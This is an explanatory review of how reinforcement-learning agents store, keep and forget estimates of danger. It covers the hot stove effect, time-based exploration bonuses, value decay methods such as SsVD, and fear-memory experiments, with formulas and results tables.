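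The rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. García and Fernández report that Chris Gaskett tested it in 2003 on a grid beside a cliff, where actions had random effects, and found it extremely pessimistic. If any step might end in a fall, however rarely, the estimate eventually reflects the fall.

Gaskett's own alternative softens the rule. As Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024), in *SQT*, describe it, the learning target mixes the best and the worst next action, with a weight β on the worst:

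y = r + γ[(1 − β) max Q + β min Q]

If the best next action is worth 10 and the worst is worth −50, a β of 0.1 gives a target of 4 before discounting. An agent that moves its estimate part of the way towards this target can lower a state's estimated value or raise it again, so the method's caution is not permanent.

Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, instead reduces the estimate to a yes-or-no flag. When an action leads to harm, or to a state where the agent has already ruled out every action, the agent permanently removes that action from its list. Ameloot proves that if some set of actions never leads to harm, the agent will never remove any of them. Because the list is finite and only gets shorter, it eventually stops changing.

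Ameloot gives the agent two actions to show why he avoids running estimates. The first always earns 1. The second earns 5 for its first 800 uses, −10 for the next 800, and keeps alternating in this way. Ordinary Q-learning with a step size of 0.25 keeps changing its estimate of the second action for as long as the pattern continues. The flagging agent gives up the second action at the first loss.

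A permanent danger flag is the right response here, even though the hazard comes and goes. The second action averages −2.5, and the count advances only when the agent uses that action, so the agent must take all 800 losses to reach the next good run. If the pattern followed a clock instead, an agent with the timetable could earn 5 in the good periods and 1 in the bad ones, for an average of 3, while a permanent flag would limit it to 1.

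Ameloot's proof also requires the set of harmful actions to be fixed. Suppose a hazard moves among ten corridors and strikes once in each. The agent eventually flags all ten and has no permitted way forward, although nine are safe at any moment. Heger's agent could still move, but if its estimates were the same for every corridor, they would no longer help it choose.

Both methods keep a separate entry for each item. In a neural network with shared weights, updates for other states could lower an estimate even though the rule never does, so taking the maximum would not guarantee permanence. García and Fernández mention a compromise that treats groups of similar states as a single state. This keeps the entries separate, but one accident then marks the whole group as dangerous.

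Storing experience separately doesn't make it permanent either. In *Map-based experience replay*, Hafez, Immisch and colleagues (2023) replaced the replay buffer with a map that merges similar states and stores the average action and reward for each move between them. This cut the number of stored samples by 40–80% on four simulated robot tasks, with similar performance. But each stored reward is a running average, so a recorded loss gradually shrinks as the agent repeats the same move without harm.

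### Fear without first-hand experience

Intrinsic fear can help only after at least one catastrophe. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to prevent even the first catastrophe by giving the agent its danger memory in advance.

The memory held 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety. Each danger example was a sequence of three moves towards a state that ends the episode, and each safe example was three moves in other directions. During training, a memory network compared the agent's recent images with the stored sequences. If the estimated match with danger exceeded a threshold, the agent received a penalty. The agent learned with PPO.

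The researchers tested the agents in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D walk in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Entering the wrong area ends the episode with no penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that anything bad has happened. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps in each of five runs.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average reward for reaching the goal |
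|---|---|---|
| PPO with no danger memory | 115.1 | 0 |
| Memory of single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Memory of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Memory of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Memory of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the agents lasted 12–18% longer than ordinary PPO. At the highest threshold they lasted slightly less time, because the agent was penalised only when its behaviour matched the examples very closely. None of the agents became good at the task. For comparison, Sanchez and colleagues cite a reward of 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy. Longer episodes are weak evidence of useful caution, since an agent can survive by avoiding the danger without making progress on the task.

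The memory of single images did much worse than no memory. It produced a small penalty at every step, so the agent did best by ending the episode early. A constant danger signal can therefore make an agent seek out the state it was supposed to avoid.

Sanchez and colleagues discuss extinction, the decline of a learned fear when its cue no longer brings harm, but they didn't test it. The danger in Sidewalk and the set of examples that defined it stayed the same throughout. The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting, because the ordinary agent never learned to reach the goal.

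### Replaying threats more often and making them larger

Another approach keeps one value function but changes the experiences it learns from. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight laboratory mice with simulated agents in an arena of 331 hexagonal cells. The mice crossed the arena to reach water while a robot "predator" chased them and delivered a puff of air if it caught them. The simulated agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. It used TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment.

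Mice and agents succeeded about equally often (86% and roughly 80% of attempts) but behaved very differently. The mice visited 77% of the arena, kept near the walls and often waited at the entrance. The agents visited 21% of it and headed straight for the goal. The agents usually needed several puffs of air before they changed their behaviour, whereas a mouse avoided the predator after one.

Han and colleagues first tried prioritised replay, which trains more often on surprising experiences. It sped up learning but hardly changed how the agent behaved. They then designed a "Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer", which alters the training data by filling a set share of each batch with negative experiences and multiplying the losses in those experiences by 200. In a short test of 5,000 steps with five random seeds, a 50% share worked best. Multipliers below 200 had little effect on behaviour, and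 larger ones slowed training without much benefit.

The multiplier lowers the risk of capture that an agent should accept. If the reward is 1 for success, -1 for capture and 0 for staying put, crossing the arena is worthwhile when the chance of capture is below 50%. If the reward for capture is -200, the chance has to be below about 0.5%. An agent trained this way is cautious because it has learned a deliberately exaggerated penalty, so its estimate is wrong from the start even if the predator never changes.

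With the larger losses, the agent explored more paths and followed the walls more, but it still didn't wait at the entrance. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty in states where the estimated values of different actions vary widely. With both changes, the overlap between the places the agents and the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. The agents waited near the start in 32.4% of runs, compared with 27.7% for mice and none for the original agent. Their average episode grew from 7.1 steps to 13.9, close to the mice's 14.0.

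These figures don't isolate the effect of the danger memory, because the agents also had the second penalty. The longer experiments relied mainly on the 200-fold multiplier, so they don't test the 50% share over the long term either. The figures measure how closely the agents resemble mice, and an agent could resemble mice closely without being any less likely to forget a danger.

The 50% share helped, while training more often on catastrophes made no difference in the intrinsic-fear experiments, but the two tests measured different things. Han and colleagues measured how well an agent learned in its first few thousand steps, whereas the intrinsic-fear researchers tested whether it would keep returning to a catastrophe it had already learned to avoid. Extra copies of a bad experience, or a larger penalty for it, could speed up early learning without preventing a later relapse.

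The predator is the most changeable hazard in any of these experiments, but only its position changes. It always heads for the place where it last saw the mouse, and if it cannot see the mouse, it searches a randomly chosen hidden cell. Han and colleagues never removed it, made it harmless or changed how it hunted, so an agent that had learned its behavior did not need to revise what it had learned.

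## Why can a danger estimate stay wrong after the danger has gone?

A danger estimate can stay too high after the danger has gone because the agent avoids the place it would have to visit to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low gets corrected, because the agent goes in, gets hurt and raises it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. The effect doesn't depend on how the agent stores its estimate, so a value function that adapts to every new experience can be just as out of date as a permanent record.

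### How fair averaging produces a biased estimate

Denrell and March wanted to explain why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change. They showed that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the agent gives up completely. Suppose that crossing a corridor has a true value of 0, but each crossing brings a random gain or loss with a standard deviation of 1. The agent crosses twice and averages the results. It then crosses ten more times if the average is positive, or never returns if the average is negative.

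Half of all such agents start with a negative average, and their mean estimate stays at −0.56 because they stop crossing. The other half start with a mean estimate of +0.56, but their ten extra crossings average zero, so their estimate shrinks to two-twelfths of that, or 0.09. The mean over all the agents is (−0.56 + 0.09)/2, or about −0.235, and about 68% of them end up believing the corridor is worse than it is. Although every agent averages its data correctly, the choice of when to stop collecting data biases the estimates.

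*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proved that the bias remains even if the agent visits a bad-looking place less often instead of avoiding it entirely. In the paper's example, an agent whose first average is negative takes one more sample instead of none. The mean estimate is then −0.141, and between 58% and 59% of agents end up with an estimate below zero.

His argument works for any distribution of payoffs. Let u be the true value, x̄₁ the average of the first k samples, and n the number of samples the agent takes afterwards. The first samples make up a share w = k/(k + n) of the final average, and

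expected final average = u + Cov(x̄₁, w)

The covariance, Cov, is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. If a good start leads to more samples, w is small after a good start and large after a bad one. The covariance is therefore negative, and the estimate is too low on average. When an agent takes h further samples after a positive start and l after a negative one, and the true value is 0, the bias is

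−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of a single payoff. Setting l to 0 gives the −0.235 of the agent that gives up. Setting l equal to h removes the bias. Noisier places suffer more, since a standard deviation of 5 makes the bias five times as large. The formula also works in reverse. A safety inspector who checks the most suspicious corridors most often will correct false alarms and miss dangers in the corridors that looked fine.

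Denrell extended the proof to running averages with a constant step size. With a step size of 0.2, the first impression has 80% of the weight after one more visit but only 11% after ten.

Bayesian learners, who start with correct beliefs about how values are distributed and give small samples less weight, don't escape the problem entirely. Denrell proved that such learners are right on average, but that most of them end up with a belief below the average true value. In his simulations with the same sampling rule, 53.4% did so when the noise in a single payoff had the same variance as the true values, and 57.7% did when the noise had five times that variance. The average is correct because the pessimists, though more numerous, have seen less evidence and hold milder beliefs than the optimists.

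In a fixed world, these biases fade if the agent keeps sampling. An agent that stays away completely keeps its error.

Experiments on people suggest that learning about harm may be particularly prone to lasting bias. *The road not taken* (2026) compared a task in which participants could earn money with one in which a good result meant that an expected unpleasant event didn't happen. Participants showed signs of this bias only in the second task, both in what they did and in the probabilities they reported.

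### A changing environment makes correct estimates wrong

The hot stove effect requires some early bad luck in a fixed environment, but in a changing one, an estimate can be exactly right when the agent stops visiting a place and become wrong later.

Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 10 for crossing a corridor with a broken floor and a penalty of 2 for taking a detour. It learns both penalties correctly and takes the detour. Someone then repairs the floor. The agent's value function still puts the corridor at −10, whatever its step size, because the agent no longer enters the corridor and so gets no new observations of it. If the value function is a neural network, training on other states can still change this estimate, but those states contain no information about the repair.

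The agent does notice changes on the route it uses. If the detour becomes dangerous, it finds out on its next trip. It therefore tends to detect changes for the worse and miss changes for the better. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how well learning can work when the evidence arrives. It tested language models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, using games where a key usually opens things but the rule sometimes changes. Because the models saw the key fail, they could shift their bets to a hammer, and they did so at almost the ideal rate. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, they put 22% on the hammer after one failure of the key and 56% after two, compared with ideal figures of 21% and 57%.

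*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of error. Prasad trained PPO agents in small grid worlds, changed the rewards, and continued the training. In one world, a "drug" tile paid a bonus on every visit, and the agents spent 68% of their time on it. When the bonus stopped, they stopped visiting it entirely. In another world, a tile on the short route to the goal gave the agents a shock, and they learned to take a long detour. When the shock stopped, they chose the short route only 20% of the time.

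The agents on the drug tile were where they could detect the change, unlike most of those on the detour. Prasad gave the agents no special memory for danger, so ordinary learning was enough to preserve the outdated avoidance. The evidence is limited because he ran each condition with only five random seeds, and one fully recovered agent would be enough to produce the 20%.

A broad rule can keep an agent away from places where nothing bad has ever happened. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent, built on the language model Opus 5, that carried written lessons from one round of a gem-crafting game to the next. It had tried fusion once, with jade and opal, and got worthless slag. Its later instructions told it never to attempt fusion at the second or third tier, even with combinations it had not tested. Its score rose from 46 to 81, then stayed at 83 for the last three rounds. This single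 case doesn't establish that the ban held the score down, and the agent couldn't find out while it followed the ban, because it could no longer test other combinations.

An agent will correct a false warning if it has to pass through the place anyway, or if it expects to lose more reward by taking the detour than by passing through. Random exploration can also correct the warning if the place is one step off the agent's usual route, but it is much less useful if getting there takes several steps. If an agent moves at random on one step in ten and has four directions to choose from, it makes any particular move it would otherwise avoid 2.5% of the time. The chance of making five particular moves of this kind in a row is about one in 100 million.

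### A bonus that grows with time

An agent can overcome this by treating a long absence as a reason to go back. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested the idea with Dyna, a family of agents that learn a model of their environment and practise in it between real moves. His Dyna-Q+ agent keeps count of the number of steps, τ, since it last tried each action in each state. It adds a bonus proportional to the square root of τ to the reward in its Q-learning update:

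Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + κ√τ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The coefficient κ sets how strongly the agent wants to recheck old knowledge.

Sutton tried the agent in two mazes that changed. In the first, he blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q agents found the new path after about 800 steps, with or without the bonus, because the old path no longer worked. In the second maze, the agents learned a long path, and after 3,000 steps he opened a shortcut but left the long path open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. The long path still worked, and the other agents' models still had a wall where the opening was, so extra practice in the model only reinforced the old route.

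The bonus works because the agent rehearses in its model. Rehearsal spreads the bonus for a distant untried action back through the values of the states that lead to it, until the values at the agent's current state favor heading there. Weatherwax (2005), in notes on a textbook exercise, used the bonus only to choose between actions and left it out of the learned values, and that agent failed to find the shortcut. Prasad met a similar problem when he offered his agents a reward for reaching a route they had learned to avoid. They never went there, so they never collected the reward, and without a model to rehearse in, they had no other way to learn about it.

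The size of the penalty determines how long the agent waits. Suppose the hazard is a single step and staying away is worth 0. The agent retries the step when κ√τ exceeds the penalty P, which takes

τ = (P/κ)² steps

| Penalty | Wait with κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 steps |
| 10 | 10,000 steps |
| 50 | 250,000 steps |

When the penalty is 25 times as large, the agent waits 625 times as long before retesting. This keeps the average loss from retesting low if the hazard is still there. An agent that receives a penalty of 2 every 400 steps loses 0.005 per step, while one that receives a penalty of 50 every 250,000 steps loses only 0.0002. But the second agent may keep avoiding a repaired corridor for 250,000 steps.

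The wait is shorter if the agent has to cross several untried cells to reach the hazard, because each cell adds its own bonus. With five such bonuses and no discounting, the waits fall to a twenty-fifth, or 16 steps for the penalty of 2 and 10,000 for the penalty of 50. How soon the agent retests the hazard therefore depends partly on the building's layout.

Rechecking also reduces reward when nothing has changed. In the shortcut maze, Sutton found that the agent with the bonus earned slightly less reward than it could have during the first 3,000 steps, and he pointed out that in a fixed environment it would eventually do worse than the agent without one. He suggested that a second learning process could adjust κ to match how changeable the environment is. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski instead derived the bonus from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty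 and compared the result with Dyna in mazes with moveable barriers. A time-based bonus alone doesn't account for how long a particular kind of hazard usually lasts, which an agent would need to know to choose a sensible time to retest.

Denrell and March identified slower or less precise learning as another protection. An agent with a small step size tries a place several times before giving up on it, so one unlucky visit is less likely to drive it away. They warned that such an agent also keeps choosing bad options for longer. Slow learning doesn't help much with a hazard that has disappeared, because an agent that correctly learned to stay away will still be avoiding the place when the hazard goes.

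A retest is useful only if the agent can act on the result. The agent described by Ameloot deletes actions, and no bonus can bring them back. If a danger map stores the maximum, the agent could make the visit, but the old mark would remain, so it would wait just as long for the next visit and learn nothing from that one either. A running average does correct the estimate, but slowly. With a step size of 0.2, a safe visit reduces a penalty of 50 to 40, and the agent then waits another 160,000 steps. After three safe visits and more than half a million steps, the estimated penalty is still 25.6. Dyna avoids most of this delay because it records the new outcome in its model and replays it many times. Decay towards a baseline would also bring the agent back, because the penalty itself would shrink.

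### The risk of going back

The square root of τ grows without limit, so the bonus eventually outweighs any finite penalty. An agent that has learned to avoid a cliff will eventually step off it again to check whether it is still there. Even if the average penalty per step is tiny, the first fall may destroy the robot.

Prasad reports a result that supports this objection. One of his comparison agents received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In a grid world where the agent had to get through a gap in a strip of lava, it succeeded only 6% of the time, while ordinary PPO always succeeded. The bonus did no harm in another world, where the better goal lay along a corridor lined with lava, and the agent reached a goal every time. The first result shows that a reward for exploring can overwhelm what an agent would otherwise learn about a lethal hazard, but it doesn't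 test Sutton's method, because the bonus rewarded novelty and not time since the last visit.

An agent could avoid the risk by observing the hazard from a distance. A robot with a camera might see from the doorway that someone has repaired the floor. The basic temporal-difference update wouldn't use that observation, because it changes only the value of the state the agent has just left. The agent would need a model or a network that connects the distant view with the danger. There is little experimental evidence on this. The mice that Han and colleagues studied were cautious even before they met the robot predator, but the predator never became harmless, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise from a distance that a danger had gone.

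Information from other agents can also replace a visit. Sanchez and colleagues based their fear memory on the way people learn about danger from others, which reduces the need to try everything in person, but their fixed set of examples included no later message that a danger had ended. They note a related weakness in copying a fixed policy from an earlier agent: the policy can steer a learner away only from states already encountered and can't adapt to new situations.

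The hot stove effect can also occur when information is shared. In Denrell's example of online reviews, if customers avoid products with bad reviews and only buyers write reviews, a bad rating lasts longer than a good one. A fleet of robots with a common danger map would have the same problem, since one robot's accident could keep all of them out of a corridor. The map helps correct this only if a robot still has a reason to go in or the repair crew can update it.

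Retesting under safe conditions has the best recent evidence. After removing the shock, Prasad penalized the detour so that the agents had to try the short route again, then gradually reduced the penalty to zero. In the final test, with no penalty, they chose the short route 90% of the time, compared with 20% for agents that had only continued training. Agents that had learned to avoid threats in general chose a feared route 93% of the time after the same treatment, up from 20%. The two results come from ten and fifteen random seeds, respectively.

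The treatment worked because Prasad already knew that the shock was gone. If it had still been there, the penalty on the detour would have pushed the agents into it. Outside a simulation, a designer would have to limit the harm in some other way, such as by sending a cheap robot first or having the robot cross the repaired floor slowly on a tether. A simulator could make the retest harmless, but it couldn't show that the real floor was safe unless someone had already checked the floor and updated the simulator.

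## Does letting unvisited estimates fade make them more accurate?

Fading makes an estimate more accurate if the old value is further from the truth than the neutral baseline is, and less accurate if the old value still holds. An agent that fades its estimates based only on elapsed time can't distinguish these cases. In a 2026 test, fading raised the average reward of existing learning methods in six changing simulated environments. The test did not cover rare, severe hazards, for which fading is riskiest.

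### How much history to use

Even an agent that visits a place at every step has to decide how far back to look. Suppose it averages its last W observations. Each observation contains noise with a standard deviation of s, and the true value drifts by up to d per step. The error of the average is roughly

s/√W + dW

The first term shrinks as more observations cancel out the noise. The second grows because the average takes in older observations, from when the value was different. The sum is smallest at

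W = (s/2d)^(2/3)

For s = 1 and d = 0.001, the best window is about 63 observations, which gives an error of about 0.19. The error rises to 0.33 with a window of 10 observations, nearly all of it from noise, and to above 1 with a window of 1,000, nearly all of it from drift.

The formula requires the designer to know the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) remove that requirement in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window until the results from the newer half and the whole window differ by more than noise can explain. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee.

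A window that suits ordinary rewards can be much too short for a rare hazard. If a hazard strikes once in 1,000 visits, a window of 63 visits contains a strike only about 6% of the time. The other 94% of the time, the agent's data contain no sign of the hazard. If the window contains one strike, the average gives a risk of one in 63, about sixteen times too high. The agent needs about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one strike, and in that time a value that drifts by 0.001 per step could move by 3. An agent may therefore need a longer memory for rare harms than for ordinary rewards.

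All of this assumes a new observation at every step. An agent that avoids the corridor gets none, so once its last observation is more than 63 steps old, it has nothing left to average. Fading gives it the baseline to use instead.

### From animals' choices to neural networks

Decay towards a baseline comes from models of rodents' choices called Q-learning with forgetting, in which only the values of actions the animal did not take fade towards the baseline b, at a forgetting rate η. Störck and colleagues cite Ito and Doya (2009), *Validation of Decision-Making Models and Analysis of Decision Variables*, and Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, as the source. Later models vary the rates. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, which modelled rats choosing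 between left and right, distinguishes a version with one rate for both learning and forgetting from a version with separate rates. *Reward foraging task and model-based analysis reveal how fruit flies learn value* compares both versions with a model that freezes the values of unchosen options. It suggests that forgetting could help an animal with many feeding sites, since remembering them all might interfere with learning about the latest ones.

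A model with forgetting can describe an animal's behaviour well even if forgetting didn't make the animal's estimates more accurate. Beron and colleagues found that mice's choices differed from an ideal observer's, but the models that matched the mice still earned close to the maximum reward. In that task a wrong choice meant a missed reward, so the results provide little evidence about forgetting an injury.

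The baseline also changes behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, a low baseline makes the modelled learner avoid options it hasn't chosen recently, while a high one makes it favour them.

These animal tasks usually have one state and a few actions, so every unchosen action can fade on every trial. A robot may have millions of states. Störck and colleagues therefore designed Space-sampled Value Decay (SsVD), which draws states at random from the whole state space and fades the values of all the actions there:

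Q(s′, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s′, a) + ηb, for each sampled state s′ and every action a

The draw does not depend on where the agent has been. The values of states on its usual route fade too, but ordinary learning keeps correcting them. How quickly an unvisited state's value fades depends on η and on how often that state is drawn. In a table of 10,000 states with one draw per step and η at 0.015, a value halves after its state has been drawn 46 times, which takes about 460,000 steps.

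A neural network has no separate entries to edit, so SsVD adds a second term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a DQN, the extra term is the average, over the sampled states ŝ, of

‖Q(ŝ, ·) − (1 − η)Q⁻(ŝ, ·) − ηb‖²

The dot stands for all the actions, and Q⁻ is a frozen copy of the network that the agent periodically refreshes. With η = 0.015 and b = 0, if the frozen copy gives an action a value of −10, the extra term trains the network towards −9.85. For Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which handles continuous actions such as engine thrust, the method samples an action along with each state.

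The target is so close to the network's own earlier value that the extra term should also reduce interference from training on other states. An improvement over plain DQN could come from either effect.

Old samples in the replay buffer can limit how far an estimate fades. For example, the buffer may still contain a penalty of 10 for entering a corridor that someone has since repaired. If the agent trains on that sample as often as it fades the corridor's value, the value settles at −9.85, almost unchanged. If it trains on the sample a hundredth as often, the value settles at −4. The value can fade completely only after the buffer has discarded the sample.

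SsVD also needs a way to generate realistic states. A robot arm's possible joint angles are known in advance, and in one of their test games, Störck and colleagues had the program generate any of the game's 2,016 possible positions. But a robot navigating a building by camera has no list of possible images to draw from, and most random images don't show anything a camera could see.

### Keeping the old value or dropping it

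After τ steps without a visit, and with one fading update per step, the error of an estimate has two parts:

error = (1 − η)^τ × (old estimate − truth now) + [1 − (1 − η)^τ] × (b − truth now)

The first part comes from what remains of the old estimate and the second from the baseline that has replaced the rest. Let S be the limit on the old estimate's error, which is its original error plus any drift since the last visit. Let D be the distance between the baseline and the truth. Störck and colleagues show that the total error is at most

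D + (1 − η)^τ × (S − D)

This limit is lowest at η = 1 (forgetting everything at once) when S is larger than D, and at η = 0 (forgetting nothing) when S is smaller. For example, suppose an estimate was exactly right at the last visit, the truth can drift by 0.01 per step, and the baseline is 0.9 away from the present truth. S overtakes D after 90 steps, so keeping the old value gives the lowest limit until then, and dropping it completely does afterwards. Störck and colleagues use a rate between 0 and 1 because a designer usually doesn't know which error is larger.

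The all-or-nothing result applies to the worst-case limit on the error. The actual error can be lowest with partial fading. Suppose a stored value of −10 fades by 1% per step towards 0. The true value is now −2 in one case, because the hazard has become milder, and still −10 in the other.

| Steps since last visit | Estimate | Error if the truth is now −2 | Error if the truth is still −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
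| 0 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | −3.66 | 1.66 | 6.34 |
| 160 | −2.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| 300 | −0.49 | 1.51 | 9.51 |
| Fully faded | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If the hazard has become milder, the estimate after 100 steps is more accurate than both the old value and the baseline, because the true value lies between them. After 160 steps the estimate passes the true value and starts to get less accurate.

At 100 steps, fading has reduced the error by 6.34 in the first case and increased it by 6.34 in the second. It therefore lowers the average error only if the hazard is more likely than not to have become milder. A designer who fades every estimate at the same rate assumes this about every hazard, including stairwells and cliffs.

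### When fading is the right inference

In *A Normative Theory of Forgetting*, Brea, Urbanczik and Senn (2014) asked in what kind of world forgetting would be the best response. They modelled an agent, based on a fruit fly, that meets an odour and either approaches it or flees. Approaching can bring reward, punishment or nothing, and which of these it brings changes at random over time. The agent finds out the current state only if it approaches.

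Without new observations, an agent's best estimate of how likely each state is drifts towards that state's long-run frequency, and it drifts faster when the environment changes faster. Letting an estimate fade is therefore correct if it fades towards that frequency and at a rate that matches the environment.

Zero is often the wrong baseline for a fading danger estimate, because it is right only for hazards that go away for good. Suppose a hazard in a corridor has a 1% chance per step of clearing and, once cleared, a 1% chance per step of returning. In the long run, it is there half the time. One hundred steps after the agent last saw it, it has about a 57% chance of being there. A danger estimate that starts at 1 and fades towards 0 by 2% per step, the rate at which the true chance approaches 50%, would be only 0.13 by then.

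A faded estimate also doesn't show how reliable it is. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 people with neural networks on a task with four options whose payoffs kept drifting. One of its models of the learners was a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. The filter pulls every estimate towards a central payoff of 50, covering half the distance in about 42 trials, and separately records how uncertain each estimate is. An option just measured at 50 and one whose estimate has faded to 50 therefore have the same value but different uncertainty. People tended to choose uncertain options, while the networks did not. An agent whose danger map stored only the faded values couldn't tell which options were uncertain, so it couldn't choose them for that reason.

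Fruit flies forget an electric shock about twice as fast as a sugar reward. Brea and colleagues attribute the difference to an asymmetry like that of the hot stove effect, since a fly that stays away after a shock would miss any improvement. An agent that plans ahead should therefore approach again while punishment is still slightly more likely than reward. In their simulations, such an agent collected more reward overall than one that considered only its next choice.

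The planning agent's belief about the odour fades no faster than the other agent's. It acts as if it forgets the punishment sooner because it takes a risk to get information, much as an agent with an exploration bonus does. The model makes reward and punishment equal in size. If the punishment could kill the fly, the information would rarely be worth the risk.

The best rate of forgetting depends on how quickly the environment changes, which an agent can learn. Flies forget more slowly when their training sessions are spread over a longer period, and faster after the meaning of an odour has switched back and forth. Brea and colleagues reproduced both patterns with an agent that estimates whether its environment is in a phase of slow or fast change. Spaced training is evidence that a danger lasts, so the agent keeps its belief for longer.

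### What it costs to forget a danger that is still there

Suppose an agent's danger estimate for a corridor is 0.9 and fades by 1% per step. The agent enters whenever the estimate is below 0.1, and the estimate takes about 219 steps to fall that far. If the hazard is still there, the agent gets hurt, the estimate returns to 0.9, and the fading starts again. Over 10,000 steps, the agent gets hurt about 45 times by a hazard it had correctly identified at the start. Cutting the fading rate to 0.1% reduces the number of injuries to about four, but the agent then stays out of a repaired corridor for almost 2,200 steps.

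The resulting pattern resembles the repeated accidents of a network that forgets its dangers, except that here the designer has chosen the interval.

Fading also gives too little weight to severity. Suppose the agent returns once its estimated penalty falls below 2, and each strike resets the estimate to the full penalty.

| Penalty for a strike | Steps before the agent returns | Strikes in 10,000 steps | Total penalty |
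|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 161 | 62 | 620 |
| 50 | 321 | 31 | 1,550 |
| 250 | 481 | 20 | 5,000 |

Each fivefold increase in the penalty adds only 160 steps to the wait, because a fading value loses the same fraction of its size at every step. The agent therefore incurs a larger total penalty from a more severe hazard. Under Sutton's square-root bonus, a hazard five times as bad makes the agent wait 25 times as long.

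A lower baseline could keep the agent from returning to the corridor. If the corridor's value fades from −10 towards −5 and the detour is worth −2, the agent never goes back, so a hazard that remains can't hurt it. But the agent also never finds out about a repair, and its estimate settles at the baseline of −5 whatever the true value is.

### How fading performed in tests

Störck and colleagues tested SsVD in six changing environments, with ten random seeds in each. Three change gradually. The motor force weakens in Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, and the cart gets lighter in Inverted Pendulum. In two versions of a lunar-landing game, the target switches at random between two pads. In ChooseBox, the agent has to pick up the right one of two boxes, which swap roles three times without changing appearance.

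The table gives the average return over all of training. Higher is better, and numbers are comparable only within a row. The base method is DQN or SAC, depending on the environment. PPO has no replay buffer, so old samples can't distort its training.

| Environment | Base method | Base method with fading | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
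| Inverted Pendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Lunar landing, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Lunar landing, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Fading did better than both the base method and a method that periodically resets the network in all six environments. It did better in four than a method that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Fading had the best average rank of the six approaches tested, at 2.0, but PPO's was 2.3 and the differences were not statistically significant. PPO had the highest return in three environments, though it failed to learn ChooseBox.

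Fading still helped when Störck and colleagues repeated the comparison in environments that didn't change, except in ChooseBox, where it made no difference. A correct value doesn't go out of date in a fixed environment, so fading must do more than remove outdated information.

In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point at every step, so no state can have a positive value, yet plain DQN came to assign very large positive values to states near the goal. Fading kept the estimates within a few tens of zero. It also seems to have drawn the agent off its usual path, because the estimates for unvisited states faded toward a baseline of 0, which is higher than any true value in that game. As the engine weakened, the states around the old route began to look attractive, and the agent tried them and found longer swings that still reached the top. In Cart-Pole, where the agent gains a point at every step,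 the same baseline makes unvisited states look worse than they are.

Fading estimates toward a deliberately high baseline is a way to make an agent explore. Störck and colleagues tried this in DeepSea, a fixed grid in which the agent finds the treasure only by making the right move at every step. On a grid 50 cells wide, random moves would succeed about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The agent with fading solved this grid reliably, helped by estimates that were much too high.

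ChooseBox gives the clearest evidence about outdated estimates, because fading helped there only when the rewards changed. It is also the closest of the six to a moving hazard, since choosing the wrong box loses up to 10 points and, after a swap, the agent has to return to a box it has learned to avoid. Störck and colleagues used a baseline of 5, which makes an avoided box look worth trying again. The average return of 1.6 was still low for a game where a quick correct choice earns almost 10, and it doesn't show how often the agent picked the wrong box while learning which one was right.

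An average return can also hide rare, severe harm. If fading helps an agent earn an extra 0.05 points per step but causes one more accident every 10,000 steps, with a penalty of 100 points, the accidents lower the average by only 0.01 points per step, so the agent scores better overall despite having more accidents. The lunar-landing games penalise crashes, but Störck and colleagues ranked the methods by total reward, which combines crash penalties with all other rewards.

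## How can a map tell that a recorded hazard has gone?

A robot can look at a place again to check whether a hazard has gone, or it can estimate the chance from how long similar hazards have lasted. Robot navigation uses both approaches because people, carts and closed doors block routes temporarily. In one simulation, a robot that learned how long each kind of obstacle lasts reached its goal in 24% less time than a robot using the best fixed rule. The robot needs either a view of the hazard from a safe distance or experience of many similar hazards.

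### Occupancy grids and map decay

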